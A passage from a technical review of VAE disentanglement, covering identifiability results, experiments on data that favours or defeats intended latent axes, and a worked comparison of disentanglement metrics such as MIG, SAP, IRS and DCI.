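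ISA-VAE divides the latents into independent groups and allows dependence within a group. An exponent sets the shape of each group's prior. A value of 2 gives a Gaussian, smaller values give a sharper peak, and larger values give a flatter top. With 50 runs per setting on dSprites, ISA-VAE had a higher mean and median MIG than the ordinary VAE at β = 1. It often scored higher than β-VAE and β-TCVAE at a similar reconstruction quality. On dSprites, the baselines reached better scores only when their reconstructions were poor.

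The exponent for dSprites was 2.2, which suits positions in a square, but 1.9 worked better for synthetic faces. A user who doesn't know how the factors are distributed cannot choose the exponent in advance. Learning the exponents avoids this problem, and on the faces it gave the highest MIG of any method, at β = 1. The most common learned exponents were 1.95, 1.98 and 2.17, so a small departure from a Gaussian seems to be enough. On Cars3D, the learned version also beat β-VAE at β = 1, but its advantage shrank as β grew.

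These priors make it possible to tell some rotations apart, but they do not make the factors identifiable in general, because the impossibility theorem also allows nonlinear warps. Guaranteeing identifiability requires further assumptions about the data or additional information.

### A prior that depends on an observed variable

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* introduces the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Each image comes with an extra variable u, such as a class label or a time index, and the prior over the latents depends on u. The latents are independent given u, but their means or variances change with u.

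In the running example, suppose that the images come in groups, and that in one group size has a variance of 4 and position a variance of 1. Within that group, the latents are still independent in code A but have a correlation of 0.6 in code B, so code B cannot satisfy the conditional prior. If only the means differed between groups, the latents in every group would still be independent with equal variances in both codes, so the two codes could not be told apart. The paper proves that the rotation remains undetermined for Gaussian latents when only their means change.

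The theorem has several requirements:

- The decoder must send different codes to different images, before any noise.
- The factors must be independent given u, with distributions from a known family.
- There must be enough sufficiently different values of u. For n Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change, the theorem needs 2n + 1 values, so five for two latents and 21 for ten.

Under these and some smoothness conditions, the data determine the factors except for their order and a separate transformation of each one. In a test on artificial time series with five sources and 40 segments, the iVAE's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, after pairing each latent with its best match. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. The paper originally extended the theorem to discrete observations, such as strictly black-and-white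 pixels, but its authors withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

A further theorem shows that training can find these factors under demanding conditions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists as an infinitely flexible model, infinite data, training that reaches the global optimum, and an encoder that can represent the true posterior. A diagonal Gaussian encoder fails the last condition whenever the latents are correlated in an image's true posterior, as in the lamp example.

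Users can partly check these assumptions by counting the groups, seeing whether the fitted variances differ between them, and testing whether the learned latents are correlated within each group. A strong correlation shows that the assumptions or the training have failed. Without a strong correlation, the real factors may still be dependent within groups, and ruling that out requires knowledge of how the data arose.

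### Generators that preserve local distances

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) requires no extra variable. It assumes local isometry, meaning that a small step of a given size in the factors changes the image by the same distance, whatever the direction and starting point. It is enough for this to hold after the factors are rescaled or linearly mixed. The paper also assumes that the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian.

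The method has two stages. The first uses Hessian eigenmaps, an older technique that runs PCA on each image and its nearest neighbours and joins the results into one map. With unlimited data, this recovers the factors up to a linear mixture. The second stage uses ICA to remove the mixture by finding the axes along which the distribution is least Gaussian. This stage would fail if two factors were Gaussian, so the method does not resolve the choice between codes A and B.

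Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of realistic images from a later version of the generator by Karras and colleagues. Each set had 3,000 images that varied in two factors, such as the pose and colour of a cat. The method recovered both factors in every set, while the baseline autoencoders did no better than PCA. On one set of cats, the average correlation with the factors was 0.97 for the method and 0.39 for an autoencoder with very low reconstruction error.

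Users can partly check local isometry without labels. Horan and colleagues take the closest 5% of image pairs and correlate their pixel distances with their distances in the code. On the cats, the correlation was 0.68 for their method and 0.12 for the same autoencoder. A rotation preserves all distances, so a high correlation cannot confirm that the axes are the right ones. Users would also have to check that the recovered latents are clearly non-Gaussian, and they would still have to assume that the factors they care about satisfy the isometry.

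The test conditions were also favourable. The factors were uniformly distributed and came from principal components of the generator's intermediate code. With only two factors, 3,000 images cover the possible combinations densely. Horan and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can mislead such methods and that millions of images would be hard to process.

The 2026 theory by Simon and colleagues relaxes local isometry: factors must still change the data in orthogonal directions, but the rates of change can vary. It also requires that dependent factors be able to take every combination of values, and the example of a ball on a field shows why. Horizontal and vertical position change the ball's location in orthogonal directions, but so do its distance and angle from a corner. On a rectangular field, the requirement favours horizontal and vertical position, because every horizontal position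 can occur with every vertical one, whereas the greatest possible distance depends on the angle. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would favour distance and angle.

Plotting one latent against another can reveal missing combinations of values, and the decoder's derivatives show whether different latents change the output in orthogonal directions. But these checks apply to the learned code and do not show that the factors a person has in mind meet the same conditions.

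*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives some evidence that finding a good code and choosing its axes can be separate steps. Plain autoencoders followed by ICA outperformed specialised models, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, in most comparisons and on average. The experiments used synthetic data chosen to fit the paper's theory. In tests by Horan and colleagues, applying ICA to the codes of plain autoencoders did not work, so the step is easy to try but not dependable.

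### Pairs of images that share factors

Pairs of images that share a property are often easier to collect than labels. For example, two photographs of the same object from different places share the object's size, even if nobody has measured it. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, study what such information can guarantee. They train a generator to produce pairs with the same distribution as the real ones. To imitate pairs that share size, they draw z₁ once for both images and draw the other latents separately for each.

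With code A, the two generated objects in a pair have the same size, as they do in the real pairs. With code B, drawing a new z₂ changes the size as well as the position, so the two generated objects differ in size. The pairs therefore rule out code B, which the single images could not do.

Pairs that share size guarantee only what Shu and colleagues call consistency, meaning that the size never changes while z₁ is fixed. They do not guarantee restrictiveness, meaning that changing z₁ changes only the size. Suppose the object's horizontal and vertical positions are independent standard Gaussians. A generator could rotate the object's position around the centre of the picture by an angle that depends on its size. Each pair would still match in size, and the positions would still have the right distribution, but changing z₁ would also move the object. Adding pairs that share both position coordinates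 excludes this generator.

Shu and colleagues prove rules for combining such guarantees. If one set of pairs ensures consistency for size and shape together, and another for shape and colour together, then shape alone is consistent. Consistency for every factor separately gives full disentanglement. These results allow the factors to be correlated but assume that each image determines its factors exactly.

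*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves a related result for pairs of observations in which some factors stay the same and the rest change. If the same factors are shared in every pair, a model can separate the shared group from the changing one, but may still mix factors within each group. If the shared set varies enough across pairs to separate every factor from the others, the factors are identifiable up to reordering and a separate transformation of each.

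Pairs can also be used to check a trained model directly, even one trained without them. The check is to encode pairs of images that share only the object's size and measure how much each latent differs within a pair. In code A, z₁ does not differ at all. In code B, its average squared difference is 1, compared with 2 for unrelated images. The sizes need not be measured, but they must match within each pair, and the other factors must vary freely. If the person collecting the pairs always photographs large objects from the left, position will be partly shared too, and a latent that mixes size and position can look more consistent than it is.

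## Checking whether the data favour the intended axes

A VAE with a diagonal encoder tends to align its latents with the directions in which the images vary most around each point. This separates the factors only if those directions match the factors, which depends on how the factors affect the pixels. Several experiments test this by keeping the factors the same and changing only how they appear in the images.

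### A small change to every image

Zietlow and colleagues started from the large differences between β-VAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds. On Shapes3D, the best runs stored wall colour and orientation in separate latents. The worst runs consistently mixed the two, with colour as the angle and orientation as the distance from the centre in the plane of two latents. Both codes were suitable for reconstructing the images, so a small change to the pixels might make training switch from one to the other.

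To find such a change, they used four steps:

1. Train several β-VAEs on the original images, and keep the runs with the highest and lowest mutual information gap (MIG).
2. Freeze both encoders and keep giving them the original images, so that the two codes stay the same.
3. Add a network that takes an image's true factor values and outputs a faint pattern to add to the image.
4. Train both decoders to reconstruct the altered images. Meanwhile, train the pattern network to lower the entangled model's reconstruction error and raise the disentangled model's.

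The pattern changes no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends only on the factor values, so the altered data set has the same factors in the same combinations. Zietlow and colleagues then trained new models on the altered images, with exactly as many latents as factors. As a control, they trained others on images with random noise of the same maximum size. These are the average MIG scores on Shapes3D over ten seeds:

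| Method | Original images | Learned pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A plain autoencoder scored 0.06 on the original images, so the pattern removed nearly all of the β-VAE's advantage. The pattern did not hurt permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method that learns from sequences by training a classifier to distinguish real successive observations from shuffled ones. Access to sequences does not explain the difference, because SlowVAE also uses them and its score fell by three quarters. It fell even though SlowVAE's prior, which assumes that factors change sparsely over time, makes the factors identifiable in theory.

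The control is less clear-cut than these scores suggest, because noise alone also reduced disentanglement. On Shapes3D, noise lowered the β-VAE's score on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement metric from 0.73 to 0.56, and the learned pattern lowered it to 0.43. Still, the pattern hurt all four VAEs on Shapes3D more than noise did, by all four metrics computed. The dSprites results are weaker. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the pattern and to 0.14 with noise, but noise hurt FactorVAE more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ so little that noise hides the less visible factors, such as rotation.

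Retuning did not solve the problem. On the altered Shapes3D images, a much larger β recovered some of the lost score, but only once the models had fewer active latents than factors. Such models cannot represent every factor separately, so the team discarded those runs.

A rough calculation shows how so faint a pattern can matter. Let u be the change in the image when one factor rises by one standard deviation, and v the change for a second factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and the decoder is close to linear, the axes that a diagonal encoder favours are rotated away from the factors by an angle θ, where

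tan 2θ = 2 u·v / (|u|² − |v|²).

Factors with nearly equal effects on the pixels are the easiest to mix. Suppose that horizontal and vertical position change the image in orthogonal directions, at rates of 10 and 9.9. Suppose also that the image contains a pattern that grows with the sum of the two positions, at a rate of 2 per standard deviation of that sum. This pattern accounts for only 2% of the pixel variance, but it turns the favoured axes by 32 degrees. For size and position in the running example, with rates of 10 and 4, the same pattern turns them by 1.4 degrees.

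*Why do variational autoencoders really promote disentanglement* disputes part of this explanation, arguing that treating the decoder as locally linear does not adequately account for disentanglement in practice. The formula is therefore only a guide, but the measured drop in scores does not depend on the explanation.

### Distance as the loss measures it

Pixels can also fail to favour the intended axes without any adversarial pattern. In *Data Overlap*, Michlo, James and Klein (2022) define the perceived distance between two images as the reconstruction error from outputting one in place of the other. With squared error, this is the average squared difference between their pixels. Encoder noise makes neighbouring codes hard to distinguish when decoding, so training tends to give nearby codes to images with a small perceived distance between them.

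In the usual benchmarks, the pixel error between two images mostly grows with the difference in their factor values. A small object differs from a slightly larger one in fewer pixels than from a much larger one, so a model can order sizes from pixel error alone. But if a chess piece always stands in the middle of a square, moving it one square changes as many pixels as moving it seven, because the old and new positions never overlap. Pixel error then gives the model no reason to place neighbouring squares next to each other in the code.

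Michlo and colleagues built a data set called XYSquares on this principle. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square has eight possible positions along each axis, which makes six factors and 262,144 images. Moving one square switches off 64 of the image's 12,288 colour values and switches on 64 others, so every move has the same perceived distance, 128/12,288 = 0.0104.

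All 64 positions of a square are equally far apart in pixel error, so shuffling them at random would leave every perceived distance unchanged. Pixel error therefore gives no reason to label the positions by row and column rather than in any other way. A convolutional network might still favour some arrangements, and Michlo and colleagues saw a few images placed closer together than the loss could explain.

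β-VAEs and Ada-GVAE, a model that learns from pairs of images sharing some factors, were trained at eight values of β and two code sizes. Even the best disentanglement scores of both models on XYSquares were far below those on the usual benchmarks. Training on pairs of images can in principle rule out a rotated code, but here it did not produce high scores in a model trained on pixel error.

Two further experiments support the explanation. The first reduced the spacing between grid positions from 8 pixels to 1, keeping eight positions per axis. At a spacing of 1 pixel, squares in neighbouring positions differ in 16 pixels and those at opposite ends of an axis differ in 112, so the pixel error reflects the order of the positions. Disentanglement scores rose as the spacing shrank.

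In the second experiment, the team kept the images the same but added a second reconstruction error to the loss, computed after blurring both the input and the output over a window of 63 by 63 pixels. Two blurred squares overlap even when the originals do not, and they overlap less the further apart they are. Both models failed to disentangle XYSquares with the original pixel error alone, but adding the blurred term substantially improved both MIG and Eastwood and Williams's score. Because the factors and images were identical in the two conditions, this is good evidence that the reconstruction loss matters. However, the team chose the blur knowing that the factors were positions, and they warn that a loss suited to one factor may make another harder to learn.

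Michlo and colleagues conclude that VAEs learn distances and only approximate disentanglement. In the running example, code B preserves all the distances, so they cannot explain a preference for code A. Perceived distance helps explain only whether a factor is laid out in order.

### When the factors are correlated

The benchmarks also contain every combination of factor values equally often. In most collected data, some combinations are rare. For example, few tall people have short feet. This can make training favour the wrong code.

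Suppose size and position in the running example have a correlation of 0.8. The latents of code A then have the same correlation, so they do not match a prior with independent coordinates. In code B, z₁ and z₂ are independent, with variances of 0.2 and 1.8, so rescaling each one makes the code match the prior exactly. Ignoring encoder noise, the total correlation is 0.51 nats for code A and zero for code B. FactorVAE with γ = 35 would therefore add 17.9 to the loss of code A, the disentangled code, and nothing to that of code B, the entangled one.

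In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove that if the factors are dependent and the prior's coordinates are independent, a model can match the distribution of the data only with an entangled code. The proof assumes that some smooth, invertible function turns the factors' distribution into the prior.

To see how far this affects real training, they made one pair of factors follow a straight line, with a spread around it of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range. For each setting they trained 180 models: six kinds of VAE, six penalty strengths and five seeds. They then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the code, with higher values meaning more entangled:

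| Correlated pair | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets. On Shapes3D, the typical uncorrelated pair stayed at about 0.09 throughout, so the effect was mostly confined to the correlated pair. Traversals of models trained on strongly correlated data often showed one latent following the line and another moving across it, as the running example predicts.

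One of these models could still reconstruct large objects at orientations that never occurred with that size in training. The codes for these new images extended the grid formed by the codes for the training images, but the grid was rotated relative to the latent axes. Good reconstruction of new combinations therefore does not show that the latents separate the factors either.

Träuble and colleagues used a small number of labels to remove much of the entanglement, fitting a linear regression to predict the two factors from the two entangled latents. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation fell only to 0.15. This method can fail when a factor has no natural order, such as an object's colour, or when the mixing involves other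 latents. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better, often giving a perfect score on Eastwood and Williams's measure, even though the pairs kept the correlation.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that minimising the mutual information between parts of the code to make them independent fails on correlated factors even with full supervision, because accurate codes for correlated factors must themselves be correlated. The paper proposes conditional independence instead, and finds that the resulting codes are more robust to changes in the correlation.

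### From rendered images to photographs

Almost all of this evidence comes from rendered images. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduced MPI3D, a data set for comparing rendered images with photographs of the same scene. A robotic arm holds an object in front of a camera, and seven factors vary: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the arm's two joint angles. The data set comes in three versions, made up of simple renderings, realistic renderings and photographs. Each version contains the same 1,036,800 combinations of factor values, so switching between versions changes the pixels but not the factors.

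The team trained 270 models, using six methods, five penalty strengths and three seeds on each version. MIG was clearly higher when they tested a model on the version it was trained on than when they moved it from renderings to photographs. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports a similar test using Kim and Mnih's score. A β-TCVAE scored 0.58 within both the renderings and the photographs, but 0.36 when moved from renderings to photographs and 0.34 in the other direction. The paper's own method, DEAR, scored about 0.95 within each version, but 0.49 and 0.56 when moved between them.

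The errors are mostly in factors that change the pixels little. Models that Gondal and colleagues trained on realistic renderings usually reconstructed the background, camera height and arm position correctly from photographs, but got the object wrong. Camera height and background colour change the pixels most. Even when tested on the same kind of images they were trained on, the best models had trouble telling a pyramid from a cone, which differ in few pixels, or olive from brown, which are similar colours.

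Training settings transferred from renderings to photographs better than trained models did. Gondal and colleagues chose the method and penalty strength that did best on renderings, then used those settings to train on photographs. This choice beat a random one 72% of the time for realistic renderings and 78% for simple ones, against 50% by chance. Later results for the codes themselves are more encouraging. In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) report that some disentanglement survives the move from synthetic to real images.

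MPI3D's photographs are still far from natural data, because the team enclosed the platform in black sheets, lit it evenly and recorded every combination of factors. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, used a robot whose joints cannot take every combination of angles. One of their 1,080 models, some of which were trained with supervision, got a perfect score, so dependent factors do not always prevent disentanglement.

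None of these experiments measures how often natural images favour the axes a person wants. Zietlow and colleagues searched for a harmful pattern and leave open whether real data have the helpful structure that this pattern destroyed. XYSquares is an extreme case, because most real objects can move by less than their own width. Träuble and colleagues studied simple linear correlations between two factors at a time, but a collection of photographs may have many unrecorded dependencies.

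### A check for data with known factors

Someone who has factor labels, or a simulator that resembles the real data, can find out before training whether the pixels favour the intended axes:

1. For each factor, collect pairs of images that differ only in that factor. Michlo and colleagues sampled at least 50,000 pairs per factor, but a few thousand should be enough to show a clear pattern.
2. Compute the perceived distance of each pair, with the same loss and image scaling as in training.
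3. Plot it against the difference in factor values, and calculate the rank correlation.
4. Compare the average distances of different factors.
5. For pairs of factors, change each one slightly from the same starting image, scale the changes to one standard deviation, and calculate θ from the formula above. Repeat this for many starting images.
6. Measure the correlations between factors in the training set.

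If the distance in step 3 rises steadily, the model can put the factor's values in order. If it stays flat, as in XYSquares, the model cannot. For a white square 16 pixels wide, the distance rises over the first 16 pixels of movement and then stays flat, which may be enough to order the positions if the data contain many small movements. If the distance rises and then falls, distant values of the factor look alike. On Cars3D, where pixel distances match the viewing angle poorly, models often used one latent for part of the rotation and another to flip the car around.

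The averages in step 4, which can be calculated without training a model, suggest which factors a model will learn first and which it may lose. On dSprites, Michlo and colleagues found averages of 0.058 and 0.056 for the two position coordinates, 0.025 for scale, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. Factors entered the code in the same order when Burgess and colleagues gradually raised its capacity. On Shapes3D, the averages for shape and scale are close, at 0.021 and 0.018, which may be one reason Kim and Mnih's models had difficulty separating them.

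Michlo and colleagues also compare these averages with the distance between random pairs, and take the lower values along factors as evidence that the factors are natural axes. This comparison cannot distinguish code A from code B, because the values are also lower along the latents of code B. With rates of 10 and 4, the average squared distance is 200 for pairs that differ only in size, 32 for pairs that differ only in position, 116 for pairs that differ in only one latent of code B, and 232 for random pairs.

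Step 5 does test whether the data favour the intended axes. If two factors change the image at rates of 10 and 4, and the cosine between the changes is 0.3, the angle θ between the favoured axes and the factors is 8 degrees. At rates of 10 and 9, the same cosine gives 35 degrees. If the changes are orthogonal and equally large, the formula gives 0/0, and the pixels favour no particular axes. The formula assumes uncorrelated factors, so if step 6 finds a strong correlation, the result may be unreliable even when θ is small.

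If the data pass this check, a disentangled code is more likely, but individual runs can still fail. On the original Shapes3D images, which favour the intended axes, the β-VAE's MIG averaged 0.60 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

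## Scoring latent variables against known factors

Someone with factor labels can test a trained model directly by encoding the labeled images and comparing the latents with the factors. There are many scores for this comparison, and a high value can mean that the code is modular, compact, or informative, depending on the score.

The sample sizes below come from Locatello and colleagues, who implemented seven of the scores in one public software library and used the encoder's mean as the latent code.

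### Holding a factor fixed

Some tests need images with chosen factor values, which usually means a simulator or a full grid like dSprites. The oldest of them is the BetaVAE score, the one Higgins and colleagues used for their β-VAE:

1. Pick a factor at random, and a value for it.
2. Draw two batches of 64 images that all have this value, while the other factors vary freely.
3. Encode the images, pair them up across the batches, and take the absolute difference in each latent.
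4. Average over the 64 pairs. The averages, one per latent, make one example, and its label is the factor held fixed.
5. Train a linear classifier on 10,000 examples and test it on 5,000 more. The score is its accuracy.

The 15,000 examples take 1.92 million encodings, more than twice the number of images in dSprites, so images recur.

In code A, fixing the size gives an average difference of 0 in z₁ and about 1.13 in z₂, and fixing the position gives the reverse, so the classifier is always right. In code B, the average difference is about 0.80 in both latents whichever factor is fixed, so the classifier does no better than chance and scores 50%. The two differences are equal only because the rotation is exactly 45 degrees. At 40 degrees, fixing the size gives differences of about 0.73 and 0.86, and fixing the position swaps them. The classifier can then identify the fixed factor from which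 difference is smaller, and it is right every time. For this reason, Chen and colleagues list this score as unable to detect whether latents line up with factors.

Kim and Mnih found another problem, a β-VAE that ignored orientation and still scored 100%, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination. Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, relies on the latent that varies least:

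1. Encode 10,000 random images and record the variance of each latent. Drop any latent with a variance below 0.05.
2. Draw 64 images that share the value of one factor, and encode them.
3. Divide each latent's variance in this batch by its variance from step 1, and note which latent has the lowest ratio. That latent and the fixed factor make one vote.
4. Collect 10,000 votes, and assign each latent to the factor it appears with most often.
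5. Collect 5,000 new votes. The score is the share in which the latent's assigned factor is the one held fixed.

This score has no classifier to tune. Code A scores 100%, and code B scores 50% because its two latents always vary equally. Chen and colleagues say the score detects misaligned axes, but in the two-factor example it stays at 100% for every rotation of less than 45 degrees, because the latent closer to the fixed factor always varies less.

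Both scores mainly measure modularity. Ridgeway and Mozer count compactness among the things the FactorVAE score covers, which seems too generous. If two latents each encode only position, neither varies when position is fixed, and the votes can assign both to position. The code then gets a perfect score even though position occupies two latents.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) is about worst cases. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, wanted to catch latents that usually follow one factor but shift when some other factor takes an unusual value. For one latent and one factor, the calculation is:

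1. Take all images with the factor at one value, and average the latent over them.
2. Vary the other factors, and find the largest distance between the latent and that average.
3. Repeat for every value of the factor, and average these largest distances, giving common values more weight.
4. Divide by the largest distance between the latent and its overall average when no factor is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

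Each latent's score is its highest across all factors. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to latents with a wider range, so inactive ones hardly count. The calculation uses the whole labelled data set, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of images.

Suppose size and position both run from −2 to 2. In code A, fixing the size also fixes z₁, so the IRS is 1. In code B, changing the position can still move z₁ by 1.41, out of a possible 2.83, so the IRS is 0.5.

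Scoring needs an extra step when the factors are correlated. If a 3D printer makes certain shapes only in certain colours, selecting images by shape also selects them by colour. Suter and colleagues reweight the images so that the remaining factors keep their overall distribution, as if an experimenter had set the shape independently of the other factors.

In one DIP-VAE, a model that penalises correlations between latents, one latent followed an object's scale almost linearly on average. It ranked in the top 18% of latents by a prediction-based score and the top 33% by a score based on mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4% by IRS, which measures the worst case, because changing the object's position or orientation could still change the latent's value a lot.

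### Counting shared bits

The mutual information between a latent and a factor is the amount by which knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the factor:

I(latent; factor) = H(factor) − H(factor | latent),

where H is entropy. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and shape, with three values, has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. A latent that determined the position exactly would share all 5 bits with it.

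Locatello and colleagues estimate these quantities by encoding 10,000 images, dividing each latent into 20 bins, and counting how often each bin occurs with each factor value. This gives a matrix with a row for each latent and a column for each factor. Chen and colleagues originally used the entire data set and the encoder's whole distribution for each image, including its noise, so values from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

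The mutual information gap (MIG) summarises the matrix column by column. For each factor, it takes the difference between the two latents that share the most information with it:

MIG = average over factors of (I_best − I_second) / H(factor).

Chen and colleagues chose the gap so that the score would drop when rotated latents each carry some information about several factors, or when a second latent repeats what the first holds. MIG therefore measures compactness, as *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out, although people often cite it as a measure of disentanglement in general. It also depends on informativeness, because a factor that the code has lost adds nothing to the score.

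Modularity, the score by Ridgeway and Mozer that shares its name with the property, works row by row. For a latent that shares Iₖ bits with factor k, and I_max with its best factor, it is

1 − Σ Iₖ² / [(K − 1) I_max²],

where K is the number of factors and the sum leaves out the best one. The score for the code is the plain average over latents.

In code B, each latent shares half a bit with each factor. Every gap is zero, and so is the modularity of each latent.

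A less symmetrical example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that a model with three latents has this matrix, in bits:

| Latent | Position (entropy 5) | Shape (entropy 1.585) |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| z₃ | 0.1 | 1.2 |

For MIG, the gap is (3.5 − 3.0)/5 = 0.10 for position and (1.2 − 0.1)/1.585 = 0.69 for shape. The average is 0.40.

With two factors, K − 1 = 1 in the modularity calculation. The three latents score 1 − (0.1/3.5)² = 0.999, 1 − (0.05/3.0)² = 0.9997 and 1 − (0.1/1.2)² = 0.993. The average is 0.997.

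The same code thus has a mediocre MIG because position is split over two latents, but nearly perfect modularity because no latent mixes the factors to any significant extent. The shares for position add up to more than its 5 bits, so z₁ and z₂ must hold some of the same information. Deleting z₂ would raise MIG to 0.69, although the code could not hold more information about position than before.

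### Predicting the factors

The other way to relate latents to factors is to predict one from the other. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, introduced the separated attribute predictability score (SAP) along with the DIP-VAE:

1. For every latent and every continuous factor, fit a straight line that predicts the factor from that latent alone, and record the squared correlation on test images. For a discrete factor, fit thresholds and record the balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally.
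2. Enter 0 for inactive latents.
3. For each factor, subtract the second-best latent's entry from the best one's.
4. Average over factors.

In code A, the squared correlations for each factor are 1 and 0, so the SAP gap is 1. In code B, they are both 0.5, so the gap is 0. Locatello and colleagues instead train a linear classifier for each factor on 10,000 images and test it on 5,000, so their SAP values are on a different scale from squared correlations.

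Kumar and colleagues proposed the SAP score because they wanted a measure that agreed better with latent traversals. On dSprites, their DIP-VAE-I beat a β-VAE with β = 60 on the BetaVAE score, 98.7 to 95.7, but the β-VAE's traversals looked better separated. The β-VAE had a much higher SAP score, 0.55 against 0.19, even though its reconstructions were blurry and had about six times the error of DIP-VAE-I's.

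Like MIG, SAP measures compactness. Kumar and colleagues note that a single latent can capture two factors even when the SAP score is high. For example, suppose z₁ stores (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ stores only noise. The SAP gap is then 0.5 for both factors, although the only useful latent mixes them equally.

Eastwood and Williams measure all three properties with a single set of predictors, or probes. Their scores are disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI), which correspond to modularity, compactness and informativeness:

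1. Train one probe per factor to predict it from all the latents together.
2. Read off how much each latent matters to each prediction. For a linear probe, the importance Rⱼₖ of latent j for factor k is the absolute value of its weight, with all variables scaled to variance 1. For a random forest, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the latent.
3. For each latent, divide its importances by their sum to get shares Pⱼₖ, and compute Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ. This is 1 if the latent matters for one factor only, and 0 if it matters equally for all.
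4. Average the Dⱼ, weighting each latent by its share of the total importance. This is the disentanglement score.
5. Do the same for each factor across the latents, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm, and take the plain average. This is completeness.
6. Measure the probes' prediction error on test images. This is informativeness.

Locatello and colleagues use gradient-boosted trees for the probes, with 10,000 training and 5,000 test images.

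With linear probes, code A scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness, while code B scores 0 for both because each factor is an equally weighted sum or difference of the latents. Both codes are perfectly informative. Eastwood and Williams accept that only informativeness remains valid for Gaussian factors like these, because the other two scores depend on an arbitrary angle.

Steps 3 and 4 also work on a matrix of mutual information, as Locatello and colleagues tested. In the example with position and shape, the three latents score 0.82, 0.88 and 0.61, with weights of 3.6, 3.05 and 1.3. The weighted average is 0.81, about twice the MIG, because storing position in two latents does not lower this score. It does lower completeness, which is 0.46.

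Position can share more bits with the latent variables than shape can, so it dominates the sums. Scaling each column to add up to 1 first, as with random-forest importances, lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.69.

Modularity does not measure how well the code covers the factors, so Ridgeway and Mozer pair it with an explicitness score. For each factor value, they train a logistic regression on the whole code to distinguish that value from the rest. They then average the areas under the ROC curves, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On images of video-game characters, raising β improved a β-VAE's modularity but worsened its explicitness.

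In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed the identifiability literature and found that the most common scores are DCI disentanglement, R² and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). R² is the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe on the whole code explains. MCC is the highest average absolute correlation that can be obtained by pairing each factor with a different latent. For code B, R² is 1 and MCC is 0.71.

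### From code A to code B by degrees

Most real codes fall between A and B, so the table shows how each score responds to a partial rotation. Its values leave out the encoder's noise. For IRS, the factors range from −2 to 2. For MIG and modularity, each Gaussian factor has 32 equally likely levels, and the bins for the latents are fine enough to lose no information.

| Score | Code A, 0° | 10° | 30° | Code B, 45° |
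|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE and FactorVAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IRS | 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Modularity | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| SAP, from squared correlations | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.15 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement, linear probes | 1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0 |
| R² of the whole code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 0.5 means something different for each metric. It is the worst possible result for the metrics in the first two rows, while for SAP it corresponds to a 30-degree rotation, and for MIG to a code that most people would accept as disentangled. Small rotations lower MIG sharply because even a little of the second factor acts like noise and hides the fine detail of the first. At 10 degrees, the best latent has lost about half of its 5 bits of information.

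The DCI result at 10 degrees looks even harsher because it is calculated from absolute weights, 0.98 and 0.17. With squared weights, the same code would score 0.80.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports that a FactorVAE model on Cars3D had a FactorVAE score of 0.708 and a DCI score of 0.135. These scores don't contradict each other, because the two metrics measure different properties, and averaging them would be meaningless.

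### What later revisions repair

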